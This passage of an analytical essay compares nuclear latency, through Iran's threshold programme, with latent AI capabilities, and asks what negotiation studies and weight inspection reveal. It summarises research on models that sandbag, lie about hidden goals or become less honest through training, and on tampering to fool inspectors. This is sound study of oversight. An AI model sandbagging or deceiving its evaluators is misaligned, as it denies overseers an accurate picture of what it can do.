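Iran relied on latency more openly than most states. In 2005 its former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said that once the country had mastered the production of nuclear fuel, "to dare to attack Iran would be foolhardy". In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of its atomic energy organisation, compared the programme to a car whose engine and gearbox Iran had already made separately. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) quotes several American officials who agreed that Iran was on the threshold of a weapon.

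Outsiders could also see much of what Iran had. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium on 13 June 2025 (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). Iran had already done much of the work of enriching this uranium to weapons grade.

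A bombing campaign against Iran began that same day. Over 12 days, Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants known to inspectors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Does the Trump administration understand how 'enriched' uranium is made into weapons?* (2026) recounts that the two countries attacked again early in 2026, less than two days after American envoys had met Iranian officials about the nuclear programme. The Irregular Warfare Initiative article describes severe losses among the people who ran the programme, including Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, who had the final say on building a weapon. According to the article, the war delayed Iran's progress by years but did not eliminate the uranium already enriched to 60%.

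Brewer's *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) studies how Iran tried to use its position as a threshold state between 2023 and mid-2025, during its first regional conflict since becoming one. In theory, the fear that Iran would respond by building a bomb should have discouraged attacks. In *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast about the article, Brewer is confident that no country will see Iran's latent deterrence as a success worth copying.

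Mehta and Whitlark inferred in 2017 that latency was more likely to harm Iran's economy and security than to help them. The strikes may be weaker evidence for this than they look, because Mehta and Whitlark were writing about Iran while the 2015 agreement limited its enrichment. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran then moved much closer to a bomb.

Fuhrmann can also account for the strikes. Two months before they began, he wrote that Iran had the technology but had not reassured its adversaries, because some American and Israeli officials believed it was determined to build a weapon. He warned that this belief was leading to calls for preventive action. He also thought Iran might be able to persuade potential attackers that enough of its programme would survive a first strike, since it could move and hide centrifuges and uranium. That argument looks weaker now, because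 the uranium does seem to have survived, but the prospect of its survival did not stop Israel and the United States from attacking.

Iran also fits Volpe's argument, because it was so close to a bomb that others no longer believed it would hold back. Its case therefore can't settle which account is right, and may not even show that latency never protected Iran. An attack on its nuclear sites had been a prospect since the public learned of one of its enrichment plants in 2002, yet 23 years passed before anyone bombed them on this scale. Latency could have helped to delay the attack, or Iran's opponents could have considered sanctions, sabotage and negotiation less harmful to themselves than an attack.

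Iran shows that knowing an opponent's capability isn't enough to prevent a fight. Its ability to enrich uranium was well known. The dispute was about what it intended to do next and whether it would keep a promise to stop, which fits Fearon's commitment problem better than private information about strength. B's inspector could describe A's weights just as accurately and still leave B's side unsure whether A's developer would restore the skill.

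Iran's capability has since become much harder to observe. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began, and the IAEA had planned to inspect it on 13 June. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report from November in which the agency says it still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites.

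The strikes have also set off a debate inside Iran over whether stopping short of a bomb was a mistake. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (Zimmt, 2026) describes growing calls to reconsider the policy. In October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader, said that if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defence minister, he would support building a bomb. As of early November 2026, the leadership had not announced a change. *Nuclear deterrence* (Press TV, 2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, quotes the secretary of the country's top security council as saying officials were debating whether to keep the pre-war doctrine and had made no new decision.

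*Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel* (Zamirirad, 2026) describes the change in Iran's nuclear doctrine so far as a move from calculated latency to calculated ambiguity. In Fuhrmann's terms, Iran would be relying more on doubt. That may make an attacker hesitate, but it gives up most of the reassurance that Fuhrmann and Volpe both consider necessary, and Fuhrmann regards doubt as the mechanism most likely to provoke an attack.

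### Where the comparison breaks down

An attacker can bomb an enrichment plant and kill the people who know how to run it. A's weights are easy to copy, so its latent capability is harder to destroy than Iran's, but its restraint is also harder to prove. Inspectors could confirm that North Korea's reactor had stopped, but if A's developer deleted the weights in front of B's inspector, B still couldn't be sure that no other copies existed.

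Reassurance is even harder when a side can restore a capability quickly. Japan might need most of a year to build a bomb, which gives other governments time to notice and respond. If A's side could restore its skill within hours, it would largely avoid Iraq's problem of finishing too late. But the middle of Volpe's range might disappear, because a side that can restore a skill overnight is always almost finished. B would have little reason to make concessions in return for a promise that A could break before B noticed. Skills that need long practice to bring out are more like the nuclear case.

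Enrichment plants are also informative because they are expensive and attract foreign pressure. Fuhrmann argues that a government is unlikely to accept both unless it seriously wants to keep the nuclear option open. A's network skill may have come largely from general training, so its presence gives B little evidence about whether A's side would ever use it. Restoring the skill also doesn't require a special building that a satellite could photograph, and a fine-tuning run on rented chips can look like any other job. B might overlook the skill, as other governments seem to have overlooked Belgium's capability, unless A's side drew attention to it and risked exposing secrets.

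Finally, the threats differ greatly in scale. Fuhrmann cites an estimate that a Hiroshima-sized bomb exploding above Houston would kill about 84,000 people. Even a small chance of that can deter an attack. If B ignores A's latent skill and is wrong, it loses a data centre, so a doubtful threat should deter B much less.

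## What observed performance shows about bargaining strength

Unless A's developer lets an inspector examine the weights, B's side can judge A only by what it does. A long record of good deals could mean that A's side had attractive alternatives, so others had to offer more, or that A is good at bargaining. Only attractive alternatives raise A's reservation value, and B can't easily tell from the record which explanation is right.

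### Fallbacks and bargaining skill

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiation tests for AI models, measures the two separately. It starts from what each side would get if the talks failed. The gain is whatever a deal adds to those two amounts combined, and the share of the gain a side takes indicates its skill at claiming value. In the original data-centre example, A can count on 0.3 without a deal and B on 0.5, so a deal adds 0.2. If A ends up with 0.45 of the capacity, it has taken 0.15 of that 0.2, or three quarters of the gain.

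An observer who sees only the final 0.45 can't work this out. If A's chance of winning a fight were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the range would be 0.4 to 0.6, and A would reach the same deal by taking a quarter of the gain. An observer who knows nothing about A's skill can conclude only that A's chance of winning is between 0.35 and 0.55. That interval is as wide as the total cost of fighting, so an observer can learn more about strength from a deal when fighting costs less. This conclusion also assumes that both sides knew A's chances. If neither company had discovered the network skill, the deal would reflect A's test scores and carry no information about the skill.

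In real markets, bargaining skill can matter more than fallback options. *Bargaining Ability and Competitive Advantage* (Grennan, 2014) studied what 96 American hospitals paid for coronary stents, the small metal tubes that hold arteries open. Hospitals paid very different prices for the same stent from the same supplier. Costs, competition and how much a hospital valued the stent set a range of possible prices, and bargaining ability determined where in that range the price fell. Grennan estimates that differences in ability explained 79% of the price variation across hospitals. Detailed records of prices and quantities could not establish this without a model of how doctors choose stents and how hospitals and suppliers bargain, so the 79% depends on that model being roughly right.

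Researchers who study AI negotiators have an advantage here, because they can set the fallbacks themselves.

### Do more capable models get better deals?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) varied the negotiators while keeping the fallbacks the same. The company recruited 69 employees who wanted to trade personal belongings and gave each a $100 budget. A Claude model interviewed them about their goods and prices, and then an agent traded for each person without checking back. Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel in December 2025. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

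People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each price difference is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. One person's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

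Each person had the same belongings and price limits in every market, so these differences came from the agents. Some of the advantage may not reflect skill at haggling, because agents also chose whom to deal with. Anthropic notes that the price figures may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

Hardly anyone noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both parties, people rated the Opus deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. These people could compare the outcomes of all four markets. A company would find it even harder to tell that the other side's agent was unusually good, because it sees only one outcome in a real negotiation.

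*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect across more than 30 models and 5,000 games in which agents divided items, bargained over treaties or decided how to fund shared projects. The researchers measured general capability by each model's rating on LMArena, where people vote between two models' answers. More capable models increased the total gain from a deal and also took more from weaker opponents. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably improve its results. Extra thinking time had helped s1 at mathematics, but A's side can't assume it would also lead to better deals.

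*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that performance no longer improved steadily with capability when the agents' interests conflicted strongly.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found a bigger exception. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, but only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. Both got nothing if they failed to agree, so neither had a better fallback.

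Within OpenAI's family, the more capable model did better. The smaller GPT-5-mini got 35% of the gain when it bought from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52% when it bought from GPT-5-mini. Between companies, a model's provider was a more reliable predictor of its share than its capability was. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to OpenAI's and Google's flagships, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% in the same role.

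These results may be compatible. Capability differs enough across 30 models to matter, but it differs less among leading models, where tendencies from each company's training may matter more. Liang and Xu don't identify what in the training produces these tendencies.

The supply-chain results also show that a bargaining record can mislead if the opponent is unknown. When Qwen3-Max bargained against itself, the buyer took 91% of the gain, but much of its success came from facing a very soft seller. Someone who saw only the buyer's results would overrate it as a negotiator. B's side would therefore need to know whom A had bargained with, as well as what A won.

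### Leverage and knowledge that agents do not use

An agent with a strong fallback should be able to demand more. If it doesn't, observers can learn little from its bargaining about how its side would fare without a deal.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, tested this with the sale of a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. By changing the prompts, the researchers gave one or both sides a better or worse alternative and more or less time pressure. A seller with a good alternative and plenty of time should get a higher price than one with neither. These are the median prices when the agents also had details about the house:

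| Model in both roles | Strong seller | Weak seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $232,500 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 |

For three of the models, the seller's position made no difference to the median price, and with o4-mini the weak seller did better. GPT-4.1-nano held more firmly to its offers when its position was strong. But when the researchers left out the details about the house, it held more firmly in the weak position.

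Shah and colleagues conclude that negotiating ability does not improve with better models. Their evidence is thin because they tested four small OpenAI models, each bargaining only against itself. A much wider comparison by Zhang and colleagues suggests that negotiating ability does improve.

More recent models respond to leverage, but less than theory predicts. Liang and Xu told their agents how quickly each side's payoff would shrink with every round of talks. The side that loses less by waiting can hold out longer, so it should get a better deal. In theory, the buyer should get about 13% of the gain when the seller is much more patient and 91% when the buyer is. When each of the nine models bargained against itself, the buyer averaged 40% and 71% in those two cases. The experiment's main factors together explained only about 15% of the variation in the split, and stated patience accounted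 for 90% of that explained portion. An observer could learn from such deals which side had the advantage, but would probably underestimate how large it was.

Agents also sometimes accept less than they should. The three least capable models made deals that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, even though they had been instructed to refuse such offers. The three flagship models never did so when bargaining against themselves. If A were one of the weaker models, its acceptance of a bad deal wouldn't prove to B that A's side had no better option.

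Agents can similarly fail to use information about the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B, a large Alibaba model, negotiate the sale of a car. The agents had to settle ten terms, including the price, warranty and delivery date. In some trials, one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers scored each side's result from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, the best possible outcome for that side.

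When only the seller had the list, its average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. With 100 trials per condition, the seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't. In its written reasoning, the seller often identified what the buyer wanted, but it then tended to offer those things without asking for enough in return. The final price followed the first price proposed much more closely than it followed how much the two sides cared about price.

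Cosentino and colleagues then made both agents write down, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in exchange. This did not make the final deals more efficient, and when both sides knew each other's priorities, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%. Someone who read the agents' reasoning would have thought them much better negotiators than their results showed. This gap between reasoning and results differs from the latent capability in A's weights because nobody had trained the agents to hide a bargaining skill. The study doesn't show whether a little training would have closed the gap.

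In another experiment, knowing the other side's reservation value, the worst price it would accept, seemed to be a disadvantage. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain over groceries and other cheap goods. In some trials, one agent knew the other's reservation value while the other knew only a range. With Claude Opus 4.7 on both sides, an informed seller took 28% of the possible gain from trade and the uninformed buyer took 69%, with the rest lost when talks failed. When only the buyer was informed, the buyer took 35% and the seller 64%. The uninformed side did better with all five models, including GPT-5.5.

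The uninformed agents usually opened with a demand the other side could not accept. They conceded later but still finished ahead. The informed agents made milder opening demands and gave away more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the uninformed agents' ignorance to a commitment to a tough position.

An inspection would give B the same kind of information. In the earlier calculations, B used its knowledge of A's reservation value to offer just enough to avoid a fight, but an AI agent bargaining for B might respond to that knowledge by offering far more than it needed to. The experiment doesn't establish that B is better off not knowing, because a deal was always possible, each model bargained only with itself, and the effect didn't appear in the smaller Qwen3-8B.

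### Getting more out of the same model

An agent's performance also depends on the software around it. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues gave models a program that kept track of the negotiation and planned each round, without changing their weights. In one job-offer exercise, pairs of business students achieved 87% of the largest possible total gain. On its own, Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80%, significantly less than the students. With the program, it achieved 90%, and no model tested with the program did significantly worse than the students.

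GPT-5 gained little from the program in that exercise because it had already reached 96% without it. Against students who had just completed a negotiation course, it took 60% of the gain in talks over the price of a property. In a more complicated negotiation over a job offer, it took 46% and the students took 54%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

So a weak result can mean that the operator has set the agent up badly. If B had judged Claude Opus 4.5 by its first results, B would have underestimated what the same weights could do the next day with better software.

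Training can change an agent's bargaining much more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-8B for profit, then had the trained model bargain against the original. A model trained as the buyer moved the average price in its favour by about 45% of the available gain. A model trained as the seller moved it by 35% or 47%, depending on the training algorithm. In the 47% case, the average price was above the original model's limit as a buyer, so the buyer typically lost money.

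The trained models also became less honest, although they were rewarded only for profit. Another model, GPT-5.2, scored honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against the agent's own interest). The score fell by 0.35 for trained buyers and by as much as 0.72 for trained sellers. Training one model to play both roles against itself led to fewer deals, so some of the possible gain was lost.

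A's side could therefore make A a much better negotiator between rounds of talks, and B's records of A's earlier deals would be out of date. But the experiment had no reference model that lacked the bargaining skill, so it doesn't establish that the skill was latent in Qwen3-8B.

The other negotiation studies don't settle this either. *Project Deal* and *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* compared different models, and *PieArena* varied the software around the models. None of these studies suppressed a known ability in some copies of a model and measured whether opponents offered those copies better terms. A direct test would also need a conflict in which the suppressed ability mattered, and it would have to state the resources and deadline for restoring that ability.

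### What B can infer from a success or a failure

B most wants to know how A would fight, but few negotiation experiments let the agents fight. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) lets two models fight in a war game where each tries to destroy the other's base. They can also exchange messages, demand surrender or agree to peace. Only one of the 54 matches among 15 models ended in an agreed peace.

The scoring explains much of this. A win earns three points and peace earns each side one, so a player with an even chance of winning expects about 1.5 points from fighting on, which is more than peace offers. Evenly matched players therefore have no bargaining range, and the game can't show how they would behave if fighting wasted value, as it does in the data-centre dispute.

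Watching fights is also a slow way to measure strength. B would need to see more than 40 fights under similar conditions to distinguish a 0.4 chance of winning from 0.55 with reasonable confidence, but the models in Ricci's game played only 3 to 15 matches each.

Tests of a particular skill can be more informative. If A breaks into a well-protected test machine without help, its side can use that skill now, regardless of A's weights or training. B no longer has to estimate what it would take to restore the skill, but it still has to judge whether A would have the same tools in a real conflict and whether the test resembles the data centre.

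A failure is much weaker evidence, because A may have the skill and not show it. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A's weights hold the network skill. A model without the skill always fails the test, and a model whose developer has suppressed the skill fails 90% of the time. If A fails, the chance that it has the skill falls only to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18

Now suppose B's side uses a better elicitation method, so that a model with the skill fails only 10% of the time. A failure then lowers the chance that A has the skill to about 2%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that a failed test is more informative when the testers tried harder to bring out the skill. A might also be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), which would make a failure less informative.

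Suppose A's side could restore the skill quickly, using almost no resources. In the earlier example with one final offer, B's best offer was 0.3 whenever it thought the chance of facing a strong A was below 0.6. B would make that offer after either test, with an 18% risk of a fight after the ordinary test and about 2% after the thorough one.

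## Whether inspecting weights tells more than watching performance

With access to A's weights, B's side could try much harder to bring out a hidden skill than it could with ordinary tests. An inspector can examine a model in several ways:

- **Watching behaviour.** The inspector reads the agent's past work or sets it tests, perhaps with a variety of prompts.
- **Reading activations.** Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, so unlike the weights they change with every input. Inspectors often train a probe, a small program that looks for a pattern in the activations, such as one that accompanies false statements.
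- **Fine-tuning a copy.** The inspector trains a copy of the model on the skill in question and measures how much it improves.

An inspector who holds a model's weights can alter its internal activity or fine-tune it. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that anyone with enough access to alter that activity could already bring out a hidden ability by fine-tuning.

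### The auditing game

In December 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic compared these methods in a contest between two teams (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. This team could switch both sandbaggers back to full strength, so it knew how much each was holding back. The other team, the inspectors, received the models' weights and test results, plus a weaker model they knew to be honest, and had to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

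In the first phase, the inspectors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and probe activations. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Their confidence that each model was sandbagging changed as follows:

| Model | Was it sandbagging? | Confidence without training | Confidence with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
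| Oak | Yes, on security challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The inspectors classified one model correctly without training and two with it. Flipping a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. The inspectors may have exaggerated their confidence, because to win outright they had to assign at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every honest model.

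Watching behaviour misled the inspectors badly. They tried sixteen unusual prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, and expected large improvements only from sandbaggers, but honest models often improved just as much. An AI tool that read transcripts flagged Baobab's 49.9% score on a science test as suspicious, because a model might aim for a score that looked neither weak nor strong. At the end of the first phase, the inspectors were confident that only Cedar should be deployed.

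Activation probes gave better evidence. They indicated deception in Cedar on many tests, and no other model had such consistently high scores. But the inspectors couldn't confirm that the probes were responding to deception, so they gave the results little weight. The probes also raised false alarms about Baobab and didn't work on Oak.

Fine-tuning was the most useful method. For each test, the inspectors trained a model on a single correct solution written by a stronger model. Cedar improved by roughly as much as it had been hiding. Oak was sandbagging only on capture-the-flag security challenges, and the inspectors ran out of time before they could train it on one. Training it on other subjects did not improve its security performance. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one correct security solution, which restored its full performance, raising its score by about 35 percentage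 points.

Oak's hidden skill was similar to A's. If B's inspector fine-tuned A only on ordinary programming and saw no change, that would be weak evidence that A had no network skill.

### Hidden ability and reachable ability

Honest models also improved with training. Baobab gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. These gains made it harder for the inspectors to pick out the sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it.

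B's offer depends on how strong A could become, so B has less need to detect whether A has been hiding anything. If Baobab's owner can raise its score by 10 points with one example, those points count towards Baobab's realizable strength. So the game probably makes weight inspection look less useful for bargaining than it is.

Fine-tuning can also overstate what was in the weights. It raised Oak's score by about 35 points, but switching off Oak's sandbagging raised the score by only 13. Some of the extra gain may have come from what Oak learned from the example. The effect is clearer in noughts and crosses, where most models won or drew nearly every time after training on one winning game. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could repeat the moves it had seen. An inspector of A would need to test the fine-tuned copy on networks unlike the one in its training example.

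The result from a single example may not apply to every kind of suppressed skill. Both sandbagging models came from the same Llama model, and the researchers had trained them to hold back. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons for sandbagging might be harder to restore. With so few models, they also can't estimate how often an inspector would be wrong.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* finds that imitation and reinforcement learning together reliably brought out hidden skills in mathematics, science and coding, even when inspectors couldn't reliably judge a model's best work. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* notes that these tasks were short and had a single step. An attack on a network has many steps, and a model could hold back at any of them.

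### What activations can add

Sometimes activations contain information that no one could get from a model's words. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Because of their training, only one was lying. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning, so a reader could not have told the lies from the honest denials. A probe of the models' activations caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

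Probes that detect statements a model believes are false could miss a suppressed skill. B's side could ask A whether it knows how to break into the data centre's network and probe the answer, but A might have no accurate belief about a skill its developer has suppressed. A can also fail a security test without saying anything untrue.

Probes may not transfer well either. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites research by Natarajan and colleagues, who found that probes varied in performance between models and generalised poorly across kinds of deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to overcome this by training on about 163,000 varied transcripts.

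Some activation methods detect things other than lies. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a check that flagged a sandbagging model from its activations on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Showing from behaviour that the model was underperforming on purpose, and not just weak, would normally have required reading many of its answers. B could use such a check to learn that something is unusual about A, but not how well A would fight after retraining.

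### Estimating the worst case by changing the weights

Testing a model with prompts can only show that it is at least as capable as the best result so far, because the tester may have missed a better prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, asked whether testers could get a more cautious estimate by changing the model itself. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, and saved versions at different stages, which gave them 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge in eleven ways, five that changed only the prompt and six that altered the activations or weights.

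The model with the best balance of unlearning and general ability answered 70% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning and 26% afterwards, about what guessing would give. The best prompt raised this only to 28%, so an observer limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But the best change to the model's internals raised it to 66%.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning methods recovered at least as much as the best of five prompting methods. On 60 models, it also matched or beat a private UK AI Security Institute prompting method that most of the researchers had not seen. Fine-tuning is therefore a fairly cautious guide to what an unknown prompt might bring out, but not a guaranteed upper limit.

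Measurements from altered models can also improve forecasts. Che and colleagues tried to predict how much the most successful prompt would recover from each model. With four measurements from prompting alone, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77. When they could include measurements from altered models, it rose to 0.83. The improvement is modest, so prompting alone had already provided much of the information needed for that prediction.

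Every unlearning method that left the model generally useful lost more than 30 points of its effect after fine-tuning for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples. The one method that resisted had badly damaged the model's ability to write. These findings come from one small model tested on multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how easily a skill like network attack would come back. But with a fine-tuning test, B can learn roughly how many examples and steps it takes to restore a skill, which it could not learn from watching A or reading its activations.

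### Which estimate is closer to the truth?

In the data-centre dispute, A's test scores suggest a reservation value of 0.3, and its weights suggest 0.6 if B takes them at face value. The true value is 0.44 when restoration costs 0.1 of the prize, works 80% of the time and always finishes before the fight ends. The test scores therefore give a slightly closer estimate than the weights, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.16.

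This ranking depends on k, the amount restoration would subtract from A's payoff. A's reservation value is 0.54 − k, or 0.3 if restoration isn't worth attempting. The weights give a closer estimate of that value when k is below 0.09, and the test scores give a closer one when k is above 0.09.

A smaller error doesn't always mean a better deal for B. The last column compares what B would get by trusting the test scores with what it would get from the best possible final offer.

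| Cost of restoration | A's true reservation value | Error of test scores | Error of weights | B's loss from trusting test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 0.24 or more | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

If B trusts the weights, it offers too much by exactly the size of the error. If it trusts the test scores, it offers 0.3, and any offer even slightly too low leads to a fight. When restoration costs 0.2, the offer based on test scores is only 0.04 too low, but B gets 0.26 from the fight when it could have kept 0.66. B would have done better trusting the weights, although their error is more than six times as large. Once restoration costs 0.24 or more, A gains nothing by attempting it, and the test scores give exactly the right offer.

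The longer restoration takes, the more accurate test scores become relative to the weights. Even if restoration lowers A's payoff by only 0.02, the weights give a closer estimate than the test scores only if the chance of finishing in time is above about 0.71. In a fight that lasts a week on average, A's side would have to finish restoration in about 2.4 days.

### Blackwell's result

B can use both estimates. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell studied when one source of information is better than another for every possible decision. An "experiment" in the paper is any observation whose result depends on an unknown fact. One experiment is more informative than another if a person who sees its result can do at least as well as a person who sees the other's, whatever the possible actions and losses.

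Blackwell proved that one experiment is at least as good as another for every rational decision-maker if someone could produce the second experiment's results by adding random noise to the first's. For example, a clear photograph is at least as useful as a blurred copy, because anyone with the photograph could blur it. Blackwell also proved the converse when the unknown fact has two possible values, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended the theory. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the full result, that the noise condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

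B can ignore a weight inspection and use only the test scores. Having both is therefore at least as informative as having the scores alone, and a lone decision-maker who interprets both correctly can't expect to do worse with the inspection than without it.

Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A has the network skill, with a true reservation value of 0.44 if it does and 0.3 if it doesn't. Without an inspection, B's best final offer is 0.3, and it expects

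0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.612

With a perfect inspection, B offers 0.44 only when A has the skill, and expects

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.56 = 0.672

The inspection is worth 0.06 of the prize to B.

An inaccurate inspector can fail to help B, but it won't make B worse off as long as B knows how inaccurate it is. Suppose an inspector flags 90% of models that have the skill and 60% of those that don't. After a flag, the chance that A has the skill rises only from 20% to 27%. B should raise its offer to 0.44 only if that chance is above about 32%, so it should ignore the flag. If B raises its offer anyway, its expected payoff is about 0.599 instead of 0.612.

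Nobody yet has reliable error rates of this kind for real inspections. If B had relied on the inspectors from the auditing game, it would have trusted Cedar and suspected all three honest models.

### How weights can still mislead

Given Blackwell's result, anyone who argues that weights are less informative than behaviour has to explain why. B might inspect the weights instead of watching A's behaviour, misread the weights, or inspect the wrong ones. A's side might also act differently because B has inspected the weights.

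An inspector who examined A's weights instead of watching its behaviour would miss information. In principle, the inspector can run a copy of A on any test and reproduce the model's own answers. But A's side also gives it tools, instructions, notes and perhaps software that plans each step, and none of that is in the weights. The weights and a record of A at work each contain information that the other lacks, so neither is simply a noisy version of the other.

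A signal that carries more information, which engineers measure in bits, is not necessarily more useful. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) shows that changing a noisy signal can increase the number of bits it carries while making it less valuable for a particular decision. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, because the new signal is not just a cleaner version of the old one. A file of billions of weights contains far more bits than a set of test scores, but that alone doesn't make it a better guide to what B should offer.

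B would misread the weights if it treated a latent skill as one A could already use. Sometimes B would still gain from the inspection. With the same 20% chance of the skill, B averages 0.64 if it offers A 0.6 whenever an inspector finds the skill, compared with 0.612 without an inspection, because B loses less by offering too much than by fighting. But if restoring the skill is too demanding for A to attempt, B would average 0.7 without an inspection and 0.64 with one it misread.

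Tampering can make either kind of evidence misleading. A's side might show the inspector different weights from the ones it uses, or retrain the agent after the inspector leaves. Faking weak behaviour would usually be easier, though, since A only has to lose or decline to compete. Slantchev (2009) argues in *Feigning Weakness* that a strong party may act weak during a crisis because surprise would help it if a fight followed. A's weak behaviour could therefore mislead B when the danger is greatest.

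B learns little from inspecting A's weights once A has passed a realistic test. Inspection is most useful after A fails one, because B can fine-tune a copy of A to find out whether the skill is missing or suppressed.

### When the other side knows about the inspection

Blackwell's result concerns a person deciding alone, whereas a bargainer faces someone who may respond to what the bargainer knows. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, illustrate the difference with a card game by Bassan and colleagues. Two players guess aloud, one after the other, whether a card is red or black. If they name the same colour, each receives $2. Otherwise, the player who is right receives $6 and the other gets nothing.

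When neither player knows the colour, the second names whichever colour the first did not. Each has an even chance of winning $6, for an average of $3. When both know the colour, both name it and receive $2 each. Being better informed therefore leaves each player $1 worse off on average.

Something similar can happen over the data centre if A makes the final demand. Suppose B doesn't know the network skill exists. B believes a fight is worth 0.5 to it, so A can demand at most 0.5. A fight is worth only 0.44 to A, so A demands 0.5 and B keeps the other 0.5. If B has inspected A's weights, and A knows this, A can demand 0.74, because B now knows that a fight is worth only 0.26 to it and has to accept.

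B's ignorance happened to help it in that example. If B had correctly believed that one agent in five had the skill, and A's demand revealed nothing about whether A had it, B would have refused any demand above 0.548 and kept 0.452. With an inspection that A knows about, B would keep 0.5 four times in five and 0.26 otherwise, which also averages 0.452. The inspection is therefore worth nothing to B on average when A makes the final demand, but it is worth 0.06 when B makes the final offer.

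In *The Positive Value of Information*, Neyman (1991) questions comparisons like the one in the card game, because they treat informed and uninformed play as two separate games. Neyman shows that if both belong to one larger game, a player can't be worse off in equilibrium when only that player's information improves. Intuitively, if B inspects A in secret, it can always act as though it hadn't.

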